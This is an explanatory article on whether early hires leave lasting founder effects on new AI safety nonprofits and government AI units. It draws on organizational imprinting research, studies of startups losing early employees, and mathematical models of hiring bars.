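# How early hires shape new AI safety organizations and government AI units

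## What a founder effect is and where it might matter in AI safety

A founder effect is a lasting influence that an organization's first members have on its later staff, habits or reputation, beyond the work those members do themselves. Biologists use the same term for what happens when a few individuals start a new population and their descendants carry the founders' mix of genes, including traits that were rare in the original population. Scholars of organizations more often write about imprinting, meaning features that an organization acquires at its founding and keeps after the conditions that produced them have gone.

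Both ideas are relevant to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because many of its organizations are only a few years old. Some are small research nonprofits funded by grants. Others are technical offices inside governments, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

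### The claim about the first ten hires

People who build companies often say that the first ten or twenty hires determine whether an organization succeeds or fails. The best-known version comes from Steve Jobs. According to Elliot's *Steve Jobs's Tips for Hiring Your A-Team*, Jobs told interviewers Rama Dev Jager and Rafael Ortiz that the first ten people determine whether a startup succeeds. O'Reilly's *Your First Ten People* recounts that he was answering their objection that a startup manager has little time to look for talent.

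The technology news site AlleyWatch quotes Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, as saying that early hires "go on to define your company" and that mediocre people cause problems in a huge company but can kill a new one. Brian Chesky, a co-founder of Airbnb, spent four months choosing his first engineer. In a 2014 talk quoted in Lattice's *How defining values and culture helped Airbnb achieve worldwide success*, he compared that hire to putting "a DNA chip" into the company, because if the company succeeded, it would have a thousand more employees like that engineer.

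*Field-Building and Deep Models* is an online dialogue between two invented characters, Albert and Ben, about hiring for groups that work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). Ben credits the startup investor Y Combinator with the lesson that the first 10 to 20 hires determine whether an organization succeeds or fails, and he infers that AI safety groups should be very selective.

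None of this is strong evidence. Jobs and Chesky were describing companies that survived, so their accounts don't show whether failed companies chose their first ten people differently. Altman had at least watched companies struggle, and he said those that made a bad early hire too often never recovered. But a company already in trouble may find it harder to attract good candidates, so the bad hire could be a result of the trouble rather than its cause.

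Early hires matter more partly because the organization is small. One person does about a fifth of the work in an organization of five, and about a hundredth in an organization of a hundred. A poor performer therefore does more harm to a small organization, even if their influence ends when they leave. A founder effect also requires that early staff differ in ways that matter from the people the organization might have hired instead, that those differences spread to people who join later, and that later recruitment, new money or a new director not erase them.

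Chesky's remark points to one way they could spread. The hiring bar is the standard a candidate must meet to be offered a job. Managers may fix it in advance or set it by comparison with current staff. If they use comparison, the first engineer helps set the standard for the second, and each new hire then helps set it for the next.

Early joiners, employees who are not founders but join in an organization's first year, are a more useful category for comparing organizations than "the first ten hires." A nonprofit may take three years to reach ten people, while a well-funded government office may hire that many in a few months.

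Ben's argument in the dialogue also suggests a limit on the claim. He concedes that restaurants and corner shops can be small without needing staff who think alike. He thinks this need depends on how far the organization's understanding of its problem has moved from what outsiders know. A founder makes thousands of decisions based on that understanding, so Ben thinks co-founders must share at least 90 percent of it. He extends the point to support staff. He says that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, could not have used a typical hiring manager in its early days because the design of its hiring process depended on its strategy.

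Albert replies that an office manager or a web designer surely does not need to share the organization's beliefs about human extinction, and he worries that people in the field hire too many people like themselves. The 90 percent figure is an illustration, not a measurement, but the disagreement can be tested against evidence. If Ben is right, early hires should matter most where the work is new and there is no established trade to recruit from. When the first government institutes opened, this was true of testing AI models for dangerous abilities but not of running a payroll.

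### Stinchcombe and the liability of newness

The research tradition behind these claims goes back to a chapter that the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe wrote for the *Handbook of Organizations* in 1965, later reprinted as Stinchcombe (2000), *Social structure and organizations*. He asked how social structure affects what happens inside organizations, which is a wider subject than early hires. By "social structure" he means the stable features of the society outside the organization, such as laws, institutions and the make-up of the population. He defines an organization as a set of stable social relations that people deliberately create to pursue specific goals continuously.

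Stinchcombe argued that organizations keep features of the period in which they were founded. American college fraternities, for example, appeared in three main waves, in the 1840s, the later 1860s and the first two decades of the twentieth century, and those from each wave kept features of their own time. This happens because founders depend on what is available to them. According to *Social Structure & Organizations*, Talking About Organizations' notes to a podcast episode on his essay, that includes the technical and economic conditions of the day, the backing of elites who control resources, and the labour market. Later writers called this effect "imprinting", a word Stinchcombe did not use.

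So his essay supports the idea that foundings leave lasting marks, but it does not show that the first employees make them. Later work made that connection, much of it on theoretical grounds. In *Imprinting by Design*, Bryant (2014) lists the features that usually persist (structure, culture, identity, networks and routines) and argues that the founding team's values and habits are one source of them. The paper reviews other studies and proposes a model but offers no new measurements. Bryant also stresses that imprints can do harm, because a venture's early history can make it hard to change.

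Stinchcombe's other lasting idea was the "liability of newness", that new organizations fail more often than old ones. He gave both internal and external reasons, which Ruef (2002) summarizes in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*: the technology may be unproven, members have to learn roles that nobody has held before, and they have to build standard procedures and trust from nothing. The lack of established roles and procedures makes a new organization fragile, but it also gives the first staff an unusual amount of influence. An established organization can tell newcomers what their job is, while the first staff of a new one have to work it out with a few near-strangers, and whatever they settle on may become the way things are done.

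The evidence for the liability is mixed. Early studies mostly found that young firms fail more often. Later ones found a "liability of adolescence", in which a starting stock of money and goodwill protects new firms at first, and the risk of failure rises as they use it up. Others found that the risk grows with age. One explanation for this last pattern is imprinting, in which an organization locks into the strategies of its early years and its environment then changes. Ruef points out that this should do no damage if the environment stays the same. AI policy and AI capabilities have both changed quickly since 2023, so a habit that suited an evaluation team in its first year could be a poor fit by its third.

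Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *“The liability of newness” revisited*, argue that most of these studies started too late because they sampled from registers of established firms, which missed ventures that failed while people were still organizing them. They used an American panel study that screened 31,845 people in 2005 to find those just starting a business, then recorded 52 kinds of startup activity month by month. They found a much higher risk of early failure than previous research had reported. Only a few starting conditions lowered this risk. The entrepreneurs' later steps, which were raising more money, establishing routines and gaining recognition from outsiders, mattered much more. This result held after the researchers controlled for financial performance.

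This counts against the strongest reading of the Jobs maxim, that the starting line-up settles the outcome, but it does not rule out a founder effect. The people who did the later work were largely the same people who had started the venture, so the study separates what founders brought with them from what they did afterwards, not early people from late ones. It also measures survival, while a founder effect concerns what kind of organization survives. A habit started by a nonprofit's third employee can persist for twenty years, whether or not it helps the nonprofit survive.

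### A test for founder effects

Every habit in an organization has some history, so it is nearly always possible to tell a story about the early days that explains it. A feature counts as a founder effect only if it meets three conditions:

1. It traces to the early staff. There is some record or testimony that they introduced it.
2. It outlasts their presence and their direct work. People who never worked with them keep it up.
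3. Funding, mission or a parent body does not explain it. Different early staff, with the same money and the same purpose, would probably have left something else behind.

Suppose two founders and three early hires set up a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. One of the early hires, an engineer, insists that a second person rerun every test before the group publishes a result. She leaves after eighteen months. Four years later the nonprofit has forty employees, and a second person still reruns every test.

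Dated records help trace where the rule came from. If the founders published their first two reports without a rerun, and the rule first appears in a memo the engineer wrote, she is a good candidate for its source. If a senior hire brought the rule from a previous employer in the third year, the organization's habit is not a founder effect.

It can be hard to judge whether a habit has persisted. Bryant draws on the psychology of "transactive memory", the way members of a group rely on one another to remember things. One person may hold a piece of knowledge while the others know whom to ask, or everyone may hold it. If only the engineer knew how to run the checks, they would stop when she left, and the group would have lost a skilled worker without having had a founder effect. If staff who never met her teach the rule to new recruits, the habit has persisted without her. A script she wrote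 that still runs unattended on a server is a borderline case, closer to a product of her work than to a habit of the staff.

Most attractive stories about founder effects fail when checked against other explanations. The nonprofit's main funder may require replication in its grant agreements. Any serious testing group may rerun its tests, because wrong results are useless to the people who rely on them. A university that hosts the group may require all its laboratories to do the same. The best check is to compare similar groups that have the same funder but different early staff. If they all rerun their tests, the engineer probably made little difference. The nonprofit's choice of subject would not be a founder effect either if it tests hacking skills only because its first grant paid for that.

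Even after these checks, what looks like an early employee's influence may really be the influence of whoever did the choosing, because founders choose early joiners who suit them and funders choose founders. Researchers have tried to get around this problem by studying firms in which an early employee died unexpectedly. An AI safety nonprofit with a dozen staff and few records will seldom allow such a clean comparison, and failure to find a founder effect there may reflect limited evidence more than the lack of an effect.

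### Two kinds of organization

A grant-funded AI safety nonprofit usually starts with a few researchers and funding promised by a foundation or wealthy donor. It may test AI models, study how they work internally, train new researchers or advise on policy. It has no shareholders and often few paying customers. It is legally independent, and a board of directors or trustees is responsible for it.

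A technical AI unit in government does some of the same research, but it is part of a larger public body. UK AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. Neither has an independent board that could overrule its parent.

| | Grant-funded nonprofit | Government AI unit |
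|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the staff | The founders or the director; the board chooses the director | Officials, under civil-service hiring rules; political leaders may have a say over the head of the unit |
| Who can dismiss them | The director, within employment law; the board can dismiss the director | The parent department or agency, under the rules for public employees |
| Who can change the mission | The board, within the organization's legal purposes | Ministers or the president's administration, and the legislature through laws and budgets |

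Funders are missing from the nonprofit column because they have no formal power over any of the three decisions. But a foundation that supplies most of a nonprofit's budget can end a project by declining to renew a grant. One foundation may also support several nonprofits at once, and when those nonprofits resemble one another, their shared funder is an obvious possible cause.

A new AI safety nonprofit is more like the firms in the research than a government AI unit is. Its founders pick their own colleagues, it can run out of money, and its first staff have to invent their roles. The adolescence studies suggest that it would face little risk of failure during its first grant and real risk when the grant ends, although this is an inference from businesses, and Ruef's sample of 766 organizations did not include nonprofits.

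Findings about survival apply poorly to government units. Ruef notes that some organizations, such as trade associations, start out in the offices of the bodies they serve and need to gather few resources, so founding disrupts them little. Similarly, a unit inside a ministry has a payroll and a legal identity from its first day. The ministry also supplies pay scales and procurement rules, and it may supply security vetting. Early staff aren't responsible for those features. They are more likely to influence what the ministry leaves open: which tests the unit runs and how it reports them, which researchers it persuades to apply, and how AI companies regard its work.

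Early staff are also subject to decisions made above them. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US Department of Commerce gave CAISI its present name that June. Working habits that survive such a change are better candidates for founder effects than those that don't. At CAISI, however, a surviving habit may come from NIST, which has been setting standards since 1901, rather than from CAISI's early staff.

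## What happens when a young firm loses an early employee

Companies with strong first staff tend to do better, but this proves little about what the staff contributed. Able people have a choice of employers, and many choose ventures that already look promising. A good business idea could both attract good staff and make the company grow, even if other recruits would have done just as well.

In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) linked payroll and tax records for more than 6 million US startups founded between 1990 and 2015. They used each person's pay in their previous job as a rough measure of skill. Startups whose first staff had earned more grew faster and closed less often. But founders who had earned more also tended to work with early joiners who had earned more, so a simple comparison can't separate the effects of the founders, the early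 joiners and the quality of the idea.

### Premature deaths as a natural experiment

To measure the effect of losing an early employee, researchers need firms that lost someone for reasons unrelated to how the firm was doing. People who resign may have seen trouble coming, and people who are fired may have caused it. An early death is much closer to chance. Choi and colleagues found about 25,000 firms in which one member of the initial team died at age 60 or younger, within six years of the founding and while still working there. The records don't give causes of death, so coworkers may have expected some of the deaths. However, the results were similar for younger and older team members, and a younger person's death is usually harder to foresee.

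The initial team means everyone who worked at the firm in its first year. The researchers divided it in two:

- **Founders.** In a corporation, these are the people who were on the payroll in the first quarter and were among the three highest earners in the first year. In a business with a single legal owner, they are the owner and the two highest-paid employees.
- **Early joiners.** These are all the other first-year employees.

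The records show pay and dates but not who had the idea for the company, so some of these "founders" are senior early hires. The imaginary nonprofit from the previous section has two founders and three early hires. If all five started in the first quarter, the three best paid would count as founders and the other two as early joiners. The estimates for early joiners therefore mostly cover lower-paid employees and may understate the importance of a first engineer or a first head of research.

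The researchers then matched each firm with a "twin" that had not lost anyone and had the same founding year, narrowly defined industry, legal form and state. The initial team members still working at the twin were also similar in number and average age, because a death is more likely in a larger or older team.

Finally, they compared how the two firms changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a firm grows from 10 employees to 12 after a death, while its twin grows from 10 to 13. The first firm still grew, but by one employee fewer, and the researchers would attribute that gap to the death. This is only reasonable if the two firms would otherwise have grown alike. The matching was imperfect, since the affected firms averaged about 16 employees in the year of the death and their twins about 14. But the researchers found no sign that the two groups had been growing differently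 before the deaths.

### How much the firms lost

The death of an early joiner reduced employment and revenue by about 6 percent over the next five years, compared with the twins. The standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 4 to 7.5 percent for employment and 4 to 8 percent for revenue. The firms recovered a little after the first year but still had not caught up ten years after the death.

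These figures replace larger ones. In a version of the paper from February 2023, Choi and colleagues reported falls of 8 percent in employment and 12 percent in revenue, and people may still quote those numbers. The data did not change, but the formula for measuring growth did. The researchers wanted to include firms that closed, and ordinary logarithms can't handle a firm with zero employees. They first used a substitute called the inverse hyperbolic sine, but other economists showed that its results can depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether revenue is in dollars or thousands of dollars. The October version uses this measure instead:

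relative change = (later size − size in the year of the death) ÷ (average of the two sizes)

The units cancel out, and a firm that closes gets a value of −2. This halved the estimated loss of revenue, so the later figures are better to use.

For a firm with 16 employees, 6 percent is about one job, so the lasting loss is roughly what one would expect if nobody ever filled the dead employee's post. This conversion is rough because a few large firms pull up the average size. Most of these firms did not collapse after losing an early joiner, but they stayed somewhat smaller than they would otherwise have been, which the paper calls a "near-permanent scar".

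Losing a founder did much more damage, mainly because many of the firms closed within a year:

| Effect compared with twin firms | Losing an early joiner | Losing a founder |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, including firms that closed | down 6% | down 25% |
| Revenue, including firms that closed | down 6% | down 29% |
| Employment at surviving firms | down 3.5% | down 7% |
| Revenue at surviving firms | down 5% | down 16% |
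| Chance of closing within one year | up 2 percentage points | up 26 percentage points |
| Chance of closing within five years | up 4 percentage points | up 24 percentage points |

Choi and colleagues repeated the analysis for deaths among people who joined in a firm's second year. Employment and revenue fell after these deaths too, but the firms largely recovered within two to three years, and by the fifth year the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They compare this with Jäger and Heining (2022), who studied deaths among ordinary employees and found that small businesses grew a little more slowly for a time and then recovered.

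This comparison is the best evidence that joining early matters in itself. Any death disrupts a small firm, and any vacancy takes time to fill, but if those were the only effects, firms should recover about as well from losing a first-year employee as from losing a second-year one. A firm may fill its most important posts first, though, so the study doesn't show whether the same person would have been easier to replace if they had joined a year later.

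*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) also supports the result for founders. It studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs in Norway and found large, lasting falls in their firms' growth and profitability. Small startups were more likely to close, while larger ones mostly survived but grew less, with sales falling by about 60 percent on average. *Entrepreneurs really do matter as study shows 60 percent sales drop* (2013), a news report on an earlier version of the paper, gave that figure for firms in general, along with a 17 percent fall in jobs.

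Sixty percent is about twice the American estimate of the revenue lost when a founder dies, but part of the gap may come from the formula used. Becker and Hvide used the inverse hyperbolic sine, and when Choi and colleagues used it too, their estimate for founders was 49 percent. Becker and Hvide also compared the deaths of entrepreneurs who managed their firms with the deaths of managers who had not founded theirs. The founders' deaths did more damage, so the harm does not seem to come only from losing a manager.

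### Organization capital as an explanation

Choi and colleagues attribute their results to organization capital, meaning the norms, routines and unwritten knowledge that belong to one organization and are hard to buy from outside. They think the first team creates much of it while working out how to run the firm, and that some of it remains known only to those people. A replacement may be just as skilled but won't know why the firm dropped its first product or which customer needs a phone call before an invoice.

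They set this out in a simple model, in which a firm's productivity is

M × (1 − χ)^κ

In the model, M is the quality of what the first team built, χ (chi) is the share of that team that has left, and κ (kappa) is the share of the leavers' knowledge that the firm loses. Suppose one of five people leaves, so χ is 0.2. If κ is 0, the firm has kept everything that person knew and productivity does not change. If κ is 1, productivity falls by 20 percent. Later hires can also be less productive than the first team at using what the team built. The model is only an illustration, because the researchers did not estimate κ or measure anyone's routines or knowledge.

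Instead, they checked whether losses were larger where organization capital ought to matter more. Several results fit:

- **Team size.** Employment fell by nearly 10 percent after an early joiner's death if five or fewer of the initial team were still active, and by less than 3 percent in larger teams.
- **Customers.** The fall was about 8 percent in industries that sell mainly to businesses or government, where firms often depend on a few close relationships, and about 4 percent in industries that sell mainly to consumers.
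- **Education.** For every extra 10 percentage points of graduates in an industry's workforce, the fall in employment was about 1.7 percentage points larger.
- **Age of the firm.** The fall was 6 percent in firms up to five years old and 10 percent in firms aged six to eleven.

Other results fit less well. The researchers found no difference between high-tech and other industries, or between industries with more and less abstract work. An early joiner's experience in a related industry also made no clear difference. If firms mainly lost unwritten technical knowledge, one might expect larger effects in high-tech industries.

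The results that do fit also have other explanations. One person is a larger part of a small team, so their death should have a larger proportional effect even if they knew nothing unusual. Firms that sell to other businesses may lose a customer who trusted that employee, and that trust is more a personal relationship than a routine. Graduates may be harder to recruit. The effect could be larger in older firms because lower-paid early joiners tend to leave first, so those who remain are more valuable on average. The researchers reply that the same is true of founders, yet the effect of losing a founder does not grow with the firm's age, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

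They also considered grief, which could make the remaining staff less productive. They doubt that it is the main cause because the losses lasted ten years and were larger when the employee who died had earned more in their previous job. The effects were similar in the industries where small firms are most common and in other industries, so the results don't come mainly from trades such as plumbing, where a business may be one person's labour.

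### Why this is not yet evidence of a founder effect

Organization capital that exists only in early employees' heads disappears when they leave, so it is not a founder effect. If colleagues had already learned everything the early employee knew, the firm should have suffered less from that employee's death.

Choi and colleagues' main example is Marissa Mayer, who joined Google in 1999 as a junior programmer, became lead architect of its home page, and left in 2012 to run Yahoo. They say that her early work continues to influence Google. If so, Google kept that influence after she left, while their study measures what firms lose when an employee dies. A firm can experience both, but a fall in revenue after a death is not evidence that the dead employee's habits spread. It also doesn't show that culture caused the fall, since losing a rare skill or a good contact could have the same effect.

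The study also can't show that a poor early hire does lasting harm. It estimates the average effect of losing an early joiner, and most early joiners were presumably useful to their firms. In the February version, Choi and colleagues note that their estimates imply a firm would grow after losing someone whose previous pay was far below the rest of the team's. But this implication comes from extending a straight line towards the bottom of the pay scale, and low previous pay is a poor measure of whether someone harms a firm.

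Deliberately replacing someone is also different from losing them by chance. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied startups backed by venture capital, whose investors sometimes replace a founder with an outside executive. In a simple comparison, startups that replaced founders did worse, perhaps because investors step in when a company is already struggling. To account for this possibility, they used changes to non-compete laws in 14 US states, which affected how easily startups could hire executives from elsewhere. With this method, replacing a founder appeared to improve performance. So losing a founder can hurt firms on average even though some do better with someone else in charge.

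### What carries over to organizations without revenue

The percentages do not carry over to AI safety nonprofits or government units, which do not depend mainly on sales and so need not shrink when they lose an early employee. The damage is more likely to appear as problems in the work itself that the researchers did not measure, such as late reports or tests that nobody else knows how to run.

The general point that early staff are hard to replace is more likely to apply. A small nonprofit that tests AI models resembles the firms with the largest losses in some ways, since it has a small, highly educated team and may depend on close relationships with a few AI companies. However, high-tech firms showed no difference, which is a reason not to assume that technical work makes the problem worse.

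Most early employees leave by resigning, usually with notice, so they can write down what they know, train a successor and answer questions afterwards. An employee who dies suddenly can do none of this. The harm from an ordinary departure may therefore be smaller than these estimates, especially if a second person already knows how to do the work. But the study does not cover cases where several people resign together or take a project with them to a new employer.

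Losing a founder could also threaten a nonprofit's funding. Medeiros (2021) found that Brazilian startups became 7 percentage points more likely to default on debt after a founder died, mainly when the founder was also a manager. A foundation that gave a grant because it trusted the director might hesitate to renew it under someone else, although this is an inference from lending to businesses. A government unit's parent department can keep paying the staff while it looks for a new head, but the unit could still lose the previous head's contacts at AI companies or knowledge of how to run a test.

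## How the first hires set the hiring bar

Early employees can influence hiring even after they leave if managers set the hiring bar by comparing applicants with current staff. Mathematicians and computer scientists have calculated how strong this influence would be in imaginary companies under several simple hiring rules. Their results show which rules would give early staff a lasting influence and how many interviews a high bar would require, but they can't show that real organizations work this way.

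### Hiring above the current average

*The Hiring Problem and Lake Wobegon Strategies* (Broder, Kirsch and colleagues, 2008) models a company that interviews applicants one at a time and decides on each immediately. The company hires anyone who scores at least as high as the average of its current staff. The title refers to Lake Wobegon, a fictional American town where all the children are above average.

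Each applicant's score is the fraction of the applicant pool they are better than. The "gap" is 1 minus the staff's average score, so if the first employee scores 0.9, the starting gap, g, is 0.1.

Suppose the company has j employees and an average gap of G. The scores of applicants who clear the bar are spread evenly between the current average and 1, so a new employee's own gap will be G/2 on average. The expected gap for all j + 1 employees is then

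(jG + G/2) ÷ (j + 1) = G × (1 − 1/(2(j + 1)))

Each hire therefore shrinks the gap by a proportion that depends only on how many people already work there. Repeating the step for n hires after the first employee gives

expected gap = g × ∏ⱼ₌₁ⁿ (1 − 1/(2(j + 1)))

The first hire multiplies the gap by 3/4, the second by 5/6 and the ninth by 19/20. The product of these factors shrinks roughly like 1/√n, so a company must become about four times as large to halve its gap. The starting gap, g, multiplies this product, so a company that starts with three times the gap of another can expect to still have three times the gap whenever the two are the same size.

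The same reasoning gives the cost. If the gap is G, a share G of applicants will clear the bar, and finding one takes 1/G interviews on average. Broder and colleagues add this up over n hires:

expected interviews = (1/g) × Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ ∏ⱼ₌₁ⁱ⁻¹ (j + 1) ln(1 + 1/j)

For the first hire, the product has no terms, so it equals 1. The total grows like n√n because the bar keeps rising. It is also divided by the starting gap, g, so a smaller gap means a longer search.

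### Two teams of ten

Suppose two nonprofits each start with one employee and make nine more hires, taking only candidates who score above the current staff average. If candidates' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap between the staff average and the top score of 1 is expected to shrink to about 0.352 times the first employee's gap. The expected number of interviews is about 18.7 divided by the first employee's gap. If one nonprofit's first employee is twice as far from the top score as the other's, that nonprofit can expect to hold half as many interviews, but its staff average after nine hires is still expected to be twice as far from the top score.

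| | First employee at the 90th percentile | First employee at the 70th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Starting gap | 10 points | 30 points |
| Expected average of all ten staff | 96.5 | 89.4 |
| Expected average of the nine later hires | 97.2 | 91.6 |
| Expected interviews to find the second employee | 10 | 3.3 |
| Expected interviews for all nine hires | 187 | 62 |

The two first employees differ by 20 points, and the averages of their finished ten-person teams differ by 7. About 2 of those 7 points come directly from the first employees rather than from the hiring bar, because each first employee counts for a tenth of their team's average. The other 5 points come from the nine later hires on each team. This is the founder effect, and it would remain even if both first employees resigned.

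With forty staff, the expected averages would be about 98.2 and 94.7. The effect is smaller on this scale, with a difference of less than 4 points, but the ratio of the gaps is still three to one.

A few percentile points matter more when the very best people are much better than the merely good ones. Krapivsky (2024), in *Hiring Strategies*, also works out the averaging rule for scores that have no maximum and follow an exponential distribution, in which a few applicants far outscore the rest. If the average applicant scores 1, someone at the 70th percentile scores about 1.2 and someone at the 90th about 2.3. Successful applicants beat the bar by 1 on average, however high it is. Nine more hires therefore raise the team average by about 1.9 whichever of the two people was hired first, and the initial difference of 1.1 never shrinks. A founder who believes that a few exceptional researchers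 produce most of the valuable work should worry more about the first hire than one who thinks that good researchers are much alike.

The higher bar requires three times as many interviews. With a first employee at the 99th percentile, the company would need about 100 interviews to find a second person and nearly 1,900 to find nine. Broder and colleagues had to fix the first employee's score in advance because, if they drew it at random, the small chance of a near-perfect first employee would make the expected number of interviews infinite.

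Screening can reduce the number of interviews without changing the quality of the team. Suppose the company only interviews people whose gap is at most twice the current average, because weaker candidates don't apply or the company rejects them on their CVs. It then needs two interviews per hire, or 18 for nine hires, whoever the first employee was. But this only works if enough people near the top of the field want the job.

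The next few hires after the first matter too. Depending on their scores, the second employee can reduce the average gap by up to a half, the third by up to a third and the tenth by up to a tenth. Two companies with equally good first employees can therefore end up with quite different average gaps through luck in the next few hires. Someone considering becoming an organization's tenth employee should expect to have much less influence on its bar than the second employee had, at least under this rule.

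### How other hiring rules change the result

A company can avoid this kind of founder effect by fixing its bar in advance. If it only hires people above the 90th percentile, its next nine hires will average the 95th percentile and take 90 interviews, whoever came first. The team of ten would then average 94.5 if the first employee was at the 90th percentile and 92.5 if they were at the 70th, and the difference would come entirely from the first employee's own score.

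Broder and colleagues object that a fixed bar never improves the staff as the company grows, and that a high one slows recruitment when the company most needs people. This is a serious drawback for a business that hopes to employ thousands, but it matters less to a nonprofit that expects to stop at twenty. A government unit that has to set its criteria before it advertises a post also uses something closer to a fixed bar, although interviewers can still compare candidates with colleagues when they decide what "meets the criteria" means.

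Companies can also compare applicants with their weakest employee, reasoning that anyone better than a current employee must be good enough. In *Hiring* (2006), a post on Google's research blog, Peter Norvig describes this as a popular approach during the dot-com boom and says that Google instead hired people better than its average employee. He simulated both rules with 1,000 candidates and a core team of ten, whose average skill was at the 75th percentile and whose weakest member was at the 65th. Interviewers could misjudge a candidate by up to 15 percent in either direction. Average skill fell steeply when the bar was the weakest employee, but not when it was the average.

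The fall comes from interview errors. With perfect interviews, nobody below the 65th percentile would be hired, and the average would rise towards 82.5, halfway between the weakest employee and the top. (Broder and colleagues print a formula for this limit that gives 17.5, which must be a misprint.) The weakest member of the first team would then set the bar permanently, a stronger founder effect than under the averaging rule. With errors, someone below the 65th percentile is eventually hired and becomes the new standard, and a later mistake can lower it again. Under the averaging rule, a single bad hire moves the bar only a little, because the bar is the average of the whole staff.

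Comparing applicants with the median employee is stricter than comparing them with the average. Broder and colleagues analyse a rule that updates the median after every second hire. If the first employee's score is g below perfect, the expected gap between the median and a perfect score is 2g/(k + 2) once the company has 2k + 1 employees, and reaching that size takes k(k + 1)/g interviews. Starting from the 90th percentile, a team of eleven would have a median score of about 97.1 after 300 interviews. Under the averaging rule, it would have an average score of about 96.6 after 218 interviews.

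The difference in the number of interviews grows with company size. For a company that starts at the 50th percentile and makes 256 more hires, the median rule takes about 33,000 interviews and the averaging rule about 5,300. In the simulations, the median rule also appears more sensitive to the first few hires, mostly because a lucky start can lead to an exceptionally good staff.

Janson (2018), in *The Hiring Problem with Rank-Based Strategies*, explains why early hires have a permanent effect under some hiring rules but not others. He studies rules that use only the ranking of candidates, which include the median rule but not the averaging rule, and examines how many people a company hires over a very large number of interviews. Under the median rule, the first few candidates largely determine that number. As the staff grows, each new hire barely moves the median, so later hires never outweigh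 the early ones. If the company instead compares applicants with, for example, its third-best employee, each strong hire moves the bar considerably, and these changes add up until the early candidates no longer matter.

In one of Janson's examples, a company that hires above the median has two employees and is choosing a third. It can require the applicant to beat either the weaker employee or the stronger one. If it sets the bar at the stronger one for this hire and then returns to its usual rule, the expected number of people it hires in the long run falls by a sixth.

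In many small organizations, whoever is free interviews applicants. Krapivsky studies a rule in which a randomly chosen employee interviews each applicant, who is hired only if they outscore that employee. Unlike the averaging rule, this can lower the average, because a weak employee may admit someone below the average. With three employees and a random first score, the expected gap is 0.324, against 0.3125 under the averaging rule. Krapivsky conjectures that the gap still shrinks like 1/√n. Every later gap still scales with the first employee's gap, because every later hire must outscore either the first employee or someone who already has.

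He also considers hiring only applicants who score higher than every member of a randomly chosen committee. If the committee has three seats and the organization has only three people, an applicant must outscore everyone. A young nonprofit that gives each staff member a veto may drift into something like this rule. When applicants must outscore everyone, each new hire halves the expected distance to a perfect score, but the waits between hires soon become extremely long.

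Norvig also describes what happens when project managers recruit for their own projects. A manager who needs help will take the best person available, even one who falls below the company's standard. In his simulation, managers who each chose the best from a pool of 2 to 14 candidates did worse than a company that first decided who met the bar and then assigned people to projects. A nonprofit's sole founder, facing a grant deadline, has the same temptation and nobody else to apply the standard.

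### What the models leave out

All these models represent each person by a single score that never changes, but real organizations need several kinds of skill. An AI safety nonprofit whose first employee is an excellent engineer can't use that engineer's score to judge an accountant. Krapivsky suggests giving each person a separate score for each task, but notes that it would then be hard to define who should get the job. The higher bar may not carry over from one kind of work to another unless staff agree on what good work looks like, which depends on culture as much as selection.

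Krapivsky also deliberately ignores resignations, layoffs and retirement. If the strongest employees leave for better-paid jobs at AI companies, the average falls and so does the hiring bar, so a founder effect could disappear much faster than the formulas imply. Broder and colleagues partly address dismissals with a rule that fires a fixed share of the lowest-ranked staff. In their model the founder, as the first employee, is always the weakest and would be fired first, because every later hire had to score at least as high as an average that started at the founder's level.

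Interviewers also make mistakes. Broder and colleagues could not extend their results to most realistic kinds of interview error and left this as an open problem. They could handle one artificial case, in which errors widen or narrow the range of people hired. Suppose a team averages 90 and means to hire only from the top 10 percent, but interview errors spread its new hires evenly over the top 20 percent. Those hires will also average 90, so the team will stop improving.

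Random errors in judging candidates partly cancel out over many hires, but biases don't. If the first three employees all studied at the same university and overrate its graduates, they may hire people with their own strengths and blind spots while believing they are raising the bar. People also tend to overestimate their own abilities, which psychologists call the "Lake Wobegon effect", and a team that overrates itself would turn away candidates who would improve it. In both cases, early staff would have a lasting influence, but little of it would be due to their actual ability.

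The strongest evidence for a founder effect would be interview scores from organizations that used different hiring rules. Norvig reports Google's policy, but he compares only simulated companies. The models are more useful for deciding how to hire than for predicting how much the first employee will matter. An organization that doesn't want its first employee's level to become its standard can write down a hiring bar before it hires anyone.

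### Where the candidates come from

The models also assume that every company draws on the same pool of applicants. In practice, early staff influence who applies, because organizations often recruit through current staff. *Network hiring, firm performance and growth* (Black and Hasan, 2022) cites an estimate that US firms make more than 30 percent of their hires through employee referrals.

An employer learns from referrals about candidates it would not otherwise have heard of, and about qualities that a CV leaves out, such as reliability. Black and Hasan review earlier studies which found that more able workers are more likely to make referrals, and that the people they refer tend to perform better and stay longer. But people mostly know others like themselves. If new staff come from the same circle as existing staff, each one can refer fewer new candidates than the last.

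Suppose each member of a five-person nonprofit knows 20 suitable candidates. If their contacts don't overlap, the group can reach 100 people. If all five came from the same laboratory and share 15 of those contacts, it can reach only 40.

Several studies use national employment records to see whether hiring through such connections helps young firms. *Entrepreneurial Founders’ Imprints, Human Capital Sourcing, and Firm Performance* (2017) is a conference paper on "pipeline hiring" (hiring repeatedly from the same outside organizations) at about 8,300 new Danish firms. Founding teams whose members had more employers and schools in common did more pipeline hiring, and firms that did more of it performed better.

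A later study, *We Go Way Back* (Rocha and Brymer, 2025), looks more directly at founders' own connections, using a Danish sample of almost the same size. It covers 8,312 firms and the 143,469 people who joined them between 2001 and 2012. The records show where founders and employees had worked and studied, and therefore which recruits came from a founder's former workplace or school. Firms that hired such people had higher sales and profits and were more likely to survive.

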